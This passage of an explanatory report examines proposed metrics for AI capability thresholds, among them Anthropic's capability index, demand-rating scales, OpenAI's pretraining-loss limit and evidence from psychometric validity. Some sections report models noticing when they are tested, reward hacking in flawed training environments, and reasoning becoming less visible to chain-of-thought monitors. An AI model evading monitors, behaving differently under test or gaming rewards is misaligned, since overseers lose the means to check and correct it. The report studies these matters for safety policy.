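Anthropic uses its own version of the index to look for a change in the pace of AI progress. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes the results among its evaluations of AI autonomy. According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and scored about 300 models. It then fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, the second line should be steeper.

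| Model where the lines meet | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope (points per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Progress sped up wherever Anthropic put the break in the trend line, but the size of the speedup depended heavily on where the break was. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is based on little besides Mythos Preview, whose score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic later reported that its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend.

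A steeper line also doesn't show why progress sped up. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by its human researchers rather than to AI. To check this, an outsider would need to know who or what had the ideas and how much computing power went into them. The slope can only prompt that investigation. The slope also reflects how a model was developed, not what that model will contribute to the next one, so a threshold based on it would be triggered late.

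### Whether a point has a meaning

A more basic objection to measuring acceleration this way is that benchmark scores alone don't show how far apart two models are. The distances depend on the curve the statistician assumes. Epoch AI presents its scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but a different curve could make those two rises unequal.

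Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 20%, 50% and 90% on one benchmark. On the curve above, with a = 1, the first step is 1.39 units and the second is 2.20, so progress has sped up by almost 60%. Statisticians sometimes use a different S-shaped curve, 1 − e^(−e^x). On that curve, the same scores give steps of 1.13 and 1.20 units, so progress is almost steady.

Data from many benchmarks can narrow the choice, but only if we assume that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape. People also design new benchmarks to separate the latest models from one another, so a bend in the trend may partly come from the new benchmarks.

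METR's time horizon uses nearly the same mathematics. Its curve is the formula above, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the model's horizon as its ability. The difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, so the result is in hours. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. This helps readers understand the size of a point, but it doesn't show whether each doubling of task length is an equal step in ability.

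This matters more for some thresholds than for others. A rule that applies to every model at least as capable overall as GPT-5 only requires ranking the models, and the ranking hardly depends on the curve. But Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the pace of progress, and a company can't show that the pace has doubled by using a scale on which the distances between models depend on an assumption. It would need other evidence, such as how long comparable research projects take with and without AI.

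### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose keeping abilities separate and comparing them with the demands of each task. They complain that people who test AI for safety speak of levels of capability that nobody has defined or put on a scale. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a rubric for each of 18 kinds of demand, with levels from 0 to "5 or above" and examples at each level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes a person.
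2. Have a language model rate every question by every rubric.
3. Give the questions to the AI model under test. For each kind of demand, find the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and call that level its ability. Only questions where no other demand is higher count toward this estimate.
4. Compare the model's abilities with the demands of a new task.

They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which gave almost 290,000 ratings. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people. They also tested 15 language models.

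An ability estimated in this way doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, got 62% of the natural science questions right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would lower its score to below 40% but leave the ability estimate at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other AI models are tested. In the *Nature* version of the work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) criticize item response theory and factor analysis because their results change with the set of models and benchmarks and soon go out of date.

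The ratings also help explain results that seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores of a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on four benchmarks, all meant to test reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The first and last scores could be used to support opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason. Its abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical GSM8K questions demand at most level 2, while questions in OlymMATH Hard demand about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but the model did slightly worse on it because it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

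Predicting new results is harder than explaining old ones, so it is the more important test. For each AI model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a given question correctly. They compared it with programs that predicted from the question's text, including fine-tuned language models. On familiar kinds of question, the ratings-based program distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best of these, and its probabilities were more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data, it predicted substantially better than the best alternative.

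But even the new tasks were written questions from benchmarks, with known answers, so the results don't show whether the method would work for laboratory tasks or hacking. The study's models, which include GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are also far behind current ones, and testing current models may require questions well above level 5.

### What a profile would mean for a threshold

On scales like these, Systems A, B and C might have the following abilities without tools.

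| | Expert knowledge | Unfamiliar problems | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| System B | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| System C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Imagine two ways of helping a novice with a dangerous procedure. Supplying facts that the novice lacks demands level 4 in knowledge and 0.5 in solving unfamiliar problems. Working out why the procedure failed, when no textbook describes the fault, demands 1 in knowledge and 3.5 in solving unfamiliar problems. System A can probably do the first and System B the second. System C can probably do neither. The ordinary mean makes the three systems look equally dangerous, and the geometric mean ranks System C highest. (With its tools, System C would stand out on a scale for long tasks, so it would need a second profile.)

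Experts can rate the demands of a weapons procedure without anyone carrying it out. This is a big advantage in biology, where evaluators can't run the real test. They could check predictions based on these ratings against results from harmless procedures with similar demands, then make predictions for the dangerous one. The last step would still be an extrapolation, and it would depend on the experts having noticed everything the procedure demands, including skills that practitioners use without realizing it.

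Comparing a system's abilities with a task's demands one at a time can also mislead when several demands are high. An ability of 4.3 means the system has a 50% chance of success on a task that demands that level, if the task's other demands are lower. If a task is at the limit of three abilities and each could fail independently, the system would succeed only one time in eight. This is one reason to use a trained predictor rather than a checklist.

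Google DeepMind also favors profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier tried with Hutter to express intelligence as a single number.

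They would give the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what percentage of the people each system beats in each faculty. These percentages are easier to interpret than ECI points, but they suit thresholds poorly. Most adults can't culture a virus or break into a bank, so beating half of them at reasoning doesn't indicate danger. A system that already beats everyone in the sample can also keep improving without its percentage changing. Zhou and colleagues' scales have no fixed maximum, and they describe what a task requires rather than how many people can do it.

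Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how weakness or strength in each faculty affects real work. They consider it essential to test a whole system on realistic tasks before deployment, and say that cognitive tests can't replace this. For dangerous capabilities, it would be sensible to use the profile to choose which realistic tests to run and to explain surprising failures, and to trigger safeguards based on the results of the realistic tests.

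## Intelligence as prediction, and the proposal to limit AI by perplexity

According to the prediction conception, the better a model predicts what comes next in text it hasn't seen, the more intelligent it is. Measuring this requires only such text, whereas measuring goal achievement, learning efficiency or ability factors requires someone to choose tasks or puzzles for the AI. Developers already train large language models to predict text, so they have a score for every model before anyone decides what else to test.

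### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. Later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, reward it for solving problems, writing code and being a good assistant.

A model that predicts well can also compress. If a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model, the sender only has to transmit the information that the model's predictions don't supply. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, showed that a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to send. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Conversely, a code that uses 3 bits for a token implicitly assigns it a probability of 1/8,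 so the best predictor is also the best compressor.

Some researchers equate compression with intelligence because compressing text well requires more than knowing spelling and grammar. Those save some bits, but to save more, a model has to learn about whatever produced the text. A column of figures with a total at the bottom takes fewer bits if the model can add, and a proof takes fewer if the model can follow it. Pachocki thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Legg and Hutter's formula uses a related idea. Its K term, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, is the environment's size after perfect compression.

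This argument is strongest for near-perfect prediction. A model can predict modestly better by learning almost anything, including how a company's programmers name their variables. Whether better prediction goes with greater ability is therefore an empirical question.

### Loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for each of the other tokens. The average gives the loss:

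loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given all the tokens before it)

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss". A lower loss means better prediction.

Suppose the model gave "like" a probability of 1/2 and "chocolate" a probability of 1/8. The losses are 0.69 and 2.08, which average about 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. That is the same perplexity as choosing among four equally likely words each time. By the same formula, a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7.

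### OpenAI's figures and proposed limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) report the main figures, and 机器之心 adds one for an unreleased model.

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
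|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

Pachocki would base the proposed common limits on perplexity and other measurements. One suggested milestone for going beyond a limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Pachocki expects the main current methods for checking alignment to work less well as the loss falls, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

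According to 机器之心, Pachocki chose this measure for several reasons besides early warning. It sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't max out as easily as ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, which is useful if that stage is itself risky.

Pachocki concedes four problems, according to Larsen and colleagues. Companies are difficult to compare, the number isn't connected to evaluations that anyone could act on, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect predictor, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody can tell from the loss alone how much room for improvement remains. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed about 60% of the avoidable loss, but if the floor is 0.2, it removed only about 30%.

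Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post about the proposal, doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. Without a workable test for whether the milestone has been met, the limit could become permanent or arbitrary.

### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the loss figures for 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speedup is roughly four to ten times.

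If the faster rate continues, OpenAI will go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and reach 0.68 about seven weeks later. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half. Pachocki thinks pretraining itself could conceivably have many breakthroughs in quick succession, as mathematics recently did, as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries.

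METR and other outsiders would need to know what went into each model to interpret the acceleration. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. If OpenAI used far more compute in 2026, the faster fall may reflect higher spending. If it didn't, its methods or data must have improved, and outsiders would then need to know how much of that improvement came from AI doing research.

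The training data could also make the acceleration look larger than it is. A model predicts code better if it has read more code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different data using benchmark questions rather than loss on a fixed text. In their small-scale experiments, better data from 2019 to 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If frontier models have improved in a similar way, their training data has changed a lot, so comparing them by loss on a fixed text could mislead.

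Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. The results on the three mixtures correlated strongly, so OpenAI's choice of code may not matter much. However, Ivanov found weaker correlations between some individual datasets, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Measuring losses on several larger and more varied sets of text would resolve much of this uncertainty.

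### What later training adds

The *Vase* article also points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models still improved enormously in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models.

This is the basis of Kaplan's main objection to a limit on loss. 机器之心 and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

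| | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

The loss can't reflect these gains because OpenAI measures it on the base model, before reinforcement learning. It also doesn't measure the benefit of thinking longer. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that a model's written chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity. That reasoning can still let a model solve a hard problem it would otherwise fail.

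Even among recent models, the gain in ability that accompanies a given fall in loss varies. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, about five times as much, but the index rose by only 4.8 points. METR also found that the rise in OpenAI's index scores had not sped up as much as the fall in its losses, according to 机器之心. The loss is still informative over longer periods. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had both the company's lowest loss, at 0.225, and its highest index score, at 186.3.

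Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss by predicting each open model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the result holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

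The link between perplexity and capability may not hold under a limit. The models Ivanov studied came out while developers were free to improve pretraining as well, and a limit would give developers a reason to put more effort into everything else. OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index in about a year, between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. Reasoning models arrived during that period, so it probably isn't typical, but it shows how much a company can achieve under such a limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

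### Would a limit make AI less safe?

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward riskier training. They could take a smaller, cheaper base model and apply much more reinforcement learning. They might also move some ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

Reinforcement learning with a badly designed reward can teach a model to earn the reward rather than do what the designer wanted. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan bases his case for stronger pretraining on four Claude models that went through the same later training. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which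 has the strongest base model, at 2.67.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because it covers only four models. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was in a test, so its good behavior might not carry over to real use. The evidence on monitoring points the other way. OpenAI found that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, so reading that reasoning reveals less of what they are doing. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the monitors can improve along with the models. Which effect is larger remains an open question. A limit on loss alone could make AI less safe if better base models are easier to align, but Pachocki's limit targets the right stage of training if their main effect is to hide reasoning.

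Another risk is that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the limit without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods could leak, or that a company could use them all at once when the limit ended, so that AI capabilities would jump close to where they would have been without it. They still favor a limit because it would provide more time, and because governments or companies could lift it gradually. They would like it much more if it also restricted research on better algorithms.

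### Gaming the number

Developers usually want good benchmark scores, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models look worse at prediction, which is easy to do. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

A subtler version would be harder to spot. If one token in a thousand contained a Z, and the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion, its average loss would rise by about 0.02. Reducing loss by that much would take nearly a year at OpenAI's pace before 2026.

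Companies could also raise the loss without trying to cheat. Kaplan mentions changing how training slows down toward the end, adding other training objectives, or using a method that doesn't predict one token at a time. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by letting it rise. To lower its score on a general capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result, which auditors could more easily detect.

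To answer this objection, Larsen and colleagues would let auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model some extra training to bring out abilities that the company had obscured. But they admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has an honest reason to change its method. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives unless a company deliberately sabotages it on a particular dataset, but that exception is serious for a binding limit.

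### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI's published losses run from 0.99 down to 0.732, and Anthropic's run from 0.313 for the first Claude down to 0.225. The two companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently, so these figures don't show that the first Claude predicted text better than OpenAI's latest model.

Suppose two models both give "chocolate" a probability of 1/8 after "I really like". The first treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 2.08. The second splits it into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1 and 1 in turn, so its losses are 2.08, 0 and 0, which average 0.69. The models made the same prediction, but the first has a perplexity of 8 and the second a perplexity of 2.

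Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common perplexity limit with no adjustment for this would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit. O'Shei (2026) makes the same criticism in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. OpenAI staff replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right about the adjustment, because if evaluators divide the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens, both models in the example score 2.08/9, or about 0.23. Ivanov also used losses that don't depend on how a model splits text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

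The same problem can affect comparisons within one company. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and, according to the *Vase* article, may not have corrected for the change. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, which tends to fit more text into each token and make each token harder to predict. The fall from 0.91 to 0.904 may therefore understate GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4. The change in method wouldn't explain the acceleration, which began almost two years later.

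### From loss to danger

O'Shei's more fundamental objection is that perplexity doesn't indicate what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

An average over ordinary text would also hide most dangerous abilities. Suppose that predicting one token in every 10,000 depends on knowing how to fix a failed virology procedure, and that a new model gives those tokens a probability of 90%, up from 1% for the old model. The average loss would fall by only 0.00045, about one five-hundredth of the fall from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model. On a test made only of OpenAI's code, the average loss might not change at all.

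The objection rules out using loss alone to trigger safeguards for biology or cyberattacks. It is weaker against using loss to choose which models need early and thorough testing, which is how Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds. Kaplan says that better algorithms have made loss a much better guide to a model's ability than its training compute, and expects that a company might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Loss would therefore probably be a better first filter than compute, as long as auditors could check it.

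Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements:

- the model's general capability after all its training, using an index such as the ECI
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved.

Independent evaluators inside the companies would test internal models before release. Anthropic plans to give these evaluators access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Kaplan also supports a waiting period after training, during which the company would test a new model before using it for AI research.

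This covers the main gap in Pachocki's proposal, because o3's gains would show up in the index, but it gives up some advantages of loss. Evaluators can measure general capability only after the later training, and the index needs a steady supply of new benchmarks that are hard enough. A high index score doesn't identify a particular danger, so a company that adopted all of Kaplan's measures would still need separate tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

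### What it would take to rank the three systems

The scores for Systems A, B and C on facts, puzzles and long tasks don't show how well each system predicts text. To rank the systems by prediction, evaluators would need the base model of each one and a shared collection of text written after all three had finished training. They would also have to calculate the loss per letter rather than per token.

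Even then, the choice of text could determine which system ranks higher. System A's store of facts should help it predict reference articles, while System B's ability to learn from a few examples should help it predict unfamiliar code that repeats its own patterns. Suppose the losses per letter were as follows.

| | Reference articles | Unfamiliar code | Half of each | 80% articles | 80% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
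| System A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| System B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| System C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

System A would rank first on a collection of mostly articles, System B would on one of mostly code, and all three would tie on an even mixture. System C's tools would not change its loss, although they let it finish tasks ten times as long.

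## What research on human tests says about predicting from scores

A loss, a puzzle score or a time horizon is useful for a threshold only if it predicts what a system could do outside the test. Psychologists have studied this kind of prediction for about a century, because schools, armies and employers use test scores to make decisions about people. They disagree about what makes a score trustworthy, but they have plenty of evidence on how well scores predict performance at work.

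### Four accounts of validity

An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks wants to know whether scores predict something else, such as good work, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. If the test is itself a sample of the job, the tester only has to show that the sample is a fair one. Construct validity is for cases in which no outcome or set of tasks fully captures what the tester wants to know. The tester then treats the score as a sign of an attribute that nobody can observe directly, and checks whether scores behave as a theory of that attribute predicts.

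In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, but not with social class or career aims. Those results would fit the anxiety explanation and make ambition unlikely.

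Evaluators could do the same for a test meant to measure skill at rescuing failed virology experiments. High-scoring models should give novices more help with harmless laboratory procedures. Training a model on records of failed experiments should raise its score more than training it on textbooks. Scores should correlate only moderately with scores on contract law. If that correlation is nearly perfect, the test is probably measuring general ability or model size. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that children's scores on intelligence tests should rise with age, but that a question that correlates at 0.95 with age is suspect.

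*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restates an influential account from 1989 and describes two faults that affect every test to some degree. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. A written virology test that never asks the model to interpret a photograph of a cell culture has this fault if real troubleshooting depends on such photographs. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores also reflect something the test isn't meant to measure. It can make a test too easy, as when someone already knows the passage in a reading test, or too hard, as when a science test requires so much reading that poor readers fail it.

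A model that saw the questions during training can score too high, like a reader who already knows the passage on a reading test. A model that refuses to answer, or lacks a tool it would have in real use, can score too low, like a poor reader who knows the science on a science test. For a danger threshold, this irrelevant difficulty is the worse fault because it makes a dangerous model look safe.

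Messick warns that even realistic simulations can contain clues that help or hinder people for irrelevant reasons. For instance, the designers of a simulated corporate network might leave an unnaturally obvious route to the target to make the task solvable. Long tasks also take so much time that a test can include only a few, which makes it hard to generalize from them to the rest of the field.

Messick counts the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity, but a harmful consequence counts against the test only if a measurement flaw caused it. For example, a threshold might delay a useful medical model. The delay counts against the test if the model is harmless and crossed the threshold only because it had memorized the questions, but if the model is dangerous, the delay is a policy problem.

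Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks testers to write out their reasoning from score to decision and check every step. For a virology threshold, the steps might be:

1. The model answered 80% of these questions correctly.
2. It would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. A model that does this well could help a novice complete a real procedure.
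4. That much help is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards.

Retesting the model with new questions supports step 2 but has no bearing on step 3. Kane's principle is that more ambitious claims need more support. An ordinary test can support the modest claim that a model deserves closer examination. The same test is far too weak to show that a model can't help anyone make a weapon, which is a very ambitious claim because it covers every user, every tool and every way of asking.

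Kane and Messick both hold that people validate interpretations and uses of scores, never the test itself. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden disagree in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores, so a good correlation alone doesn't make a test valid.

This standard is hard for a danger threshold to meet, because the ability to make a biological weapon may not be a single attribute. If it is a bundle of separate skills, evaluators need a test for each one, and a single overall score doesn't measure any one attribute. The standard also explains how a useful correlation can fail. Shoe size predicts vocabulary across children of different ages, but not among children of the same age. Similarly, a virology test that merely tracked model size would predict danger only until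 someone trained a small model specifically to guide laboratory work.

Borsboom and colleagues offer the better standard for designing a test, because developers keep changing their models in ways that break correlations with no cause behind them. But a regulator could have a perfect measure of an attribute and still not know how much of it is too much, and Kane's approach covers that decision.

### How well tests predict job performance

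Employers usually judge a test by the correlation between people's scores and their job performance, often as rated by supervisors. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of selecting employees. It estimated the correlation for tests of general ability at 0.51, and for decades psychologists treated general ability as the outstanding predictor. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31.

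| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Level exceeded in about 90% of settings (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The last column matters because a test that works well on average can be nearly useless in a particular workplace. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, have the highest average, but job knowledge tests vary less across settings.

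### The dispute over restricted range

Much of the gap between 0.51 and 0.31 comes from one statistical correction. An employer finds out how well people perform only if it hires them. If it hires only high scorers, its employees' scores differ less than the applicants' scores did, and this narrower range weakens the correlation. To estimate the correlation among all applicants, psychologists use a formula that Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) set out in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*:

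corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the correlation among employees. U is the spread of scores among all applicants, measured by the standard deviation, divided by the spread among employees. If r is 0.30 and U is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.45 / √(1 + 1.25 × 0.09), or about 0.43.

The 0.51 came from studies of a test battery used by the US Employment Service. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he used the spread of scores among workers in all the jobs combined instead, which gave a U of 1.5. Sackett and colleagues find this implausible because about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had presumably hired in some other way. Hiring the top half of applicants by test score cuts the spread of scores to 60% of what it was. But hiring the top 30% by another method that correlates at 0.5 with the test leaves about 90% of the spread. In a later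 set of 264 similar studies, U was only 1.06, which would raise a correlation of 0.30 to 0.32.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that the battery's manual gives the spread of scores in every sample, and that these figures show a restricted range. The cause of the restriction does not matter to their argument. Employers can narrow the range by dismissing weak workers and promoting strong ones, and workers can narrow it by moving into jobs that suit them. Ones and Viswesvaran also point out that studies of applicants and of existing employees have found similar correlations, which suggests that the range is about equally narrow in both groups.

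They concede that applicants for a particular job may vary about 10% less than the whole workforce. That would reduce a U of 1.5 to 1.35, and the correction would then raise 0.30 to about 0.39. They oppose omitting the correction out of caution, because a deliberately conservative estimate is biased. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett's team replies to another group of critics that it favors the correction whenever the necessary data exist and would otherwise accept a modest underestimate.

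The critics have a good case for some correction, but newer data make it hard to defend 0.51 for today's jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Ones and Viswesvaran had objected to a similar analysis, arguing that researchers in recent decades may have published mainly studies that contradicted the old consensus.

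Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, think the decline is real and comes from the labor market. As more people get degrees and more employers require them, the applicants for any given job become more alike, so an ability test has smaller differences to measure. They conclude that many validity estimates eventually go out of date. The debate continues, and in 2025 Ones and Viswesvaran joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues in writing *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

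Whichever side is right, a test score leaves much uncertainty about how one person will perform. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.51, a person with an above-average score has a 67% chance of above-average performance. At 0.31 the chance is 60%, and at 0.22 it is 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A large employer can profit from such a small advantage because it adds up over thousands of hires, but a regulator deciding about one powerful model does not get that benefit.

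### What the job studies suggest for thresholds

Tests specific to a job now appear to be better predictors than tests of general ability. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take this as support for sampling the work itself rather than measuring a psychological attribute that seems relevant to it. The parallel for AI, consistent with the goal-achievement conception, is to test models on parts of the dangerous task and give less weight to an index of general capability.

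Job knowledge tests and work samples suit people who already know the job, so employers can't sensibly use them on beginners who will learn it after being hired. Evaluators face a similar limit with new dangers, because they can't sample a task that nobody has described.

A knowledge test also may not work equally well for AI. In people, general ability improves performance partly by helping them acquire job knowledge, so a good knowledge score is usually a sign of ability too. None of the employees behind the 0.40 figure was like System A, which knows 95% of the expert facts but solves only 20% of unfamiliar puzzles.

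The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of test. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army study in which general ability correlated at only 0.15 with ratings of soldiers' performance but at 0.65 with their proficiency at general soldiering tasks. Ratings partly reflect effort, discipline and whether the rater likes the person. A capability threshold concerns what a system can do when someone is trying hard to use it, so proficiency is the closer parallel, and the low correlations with ratings may understate how well scores predict it. However, proficiency was also measured with a test, and people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

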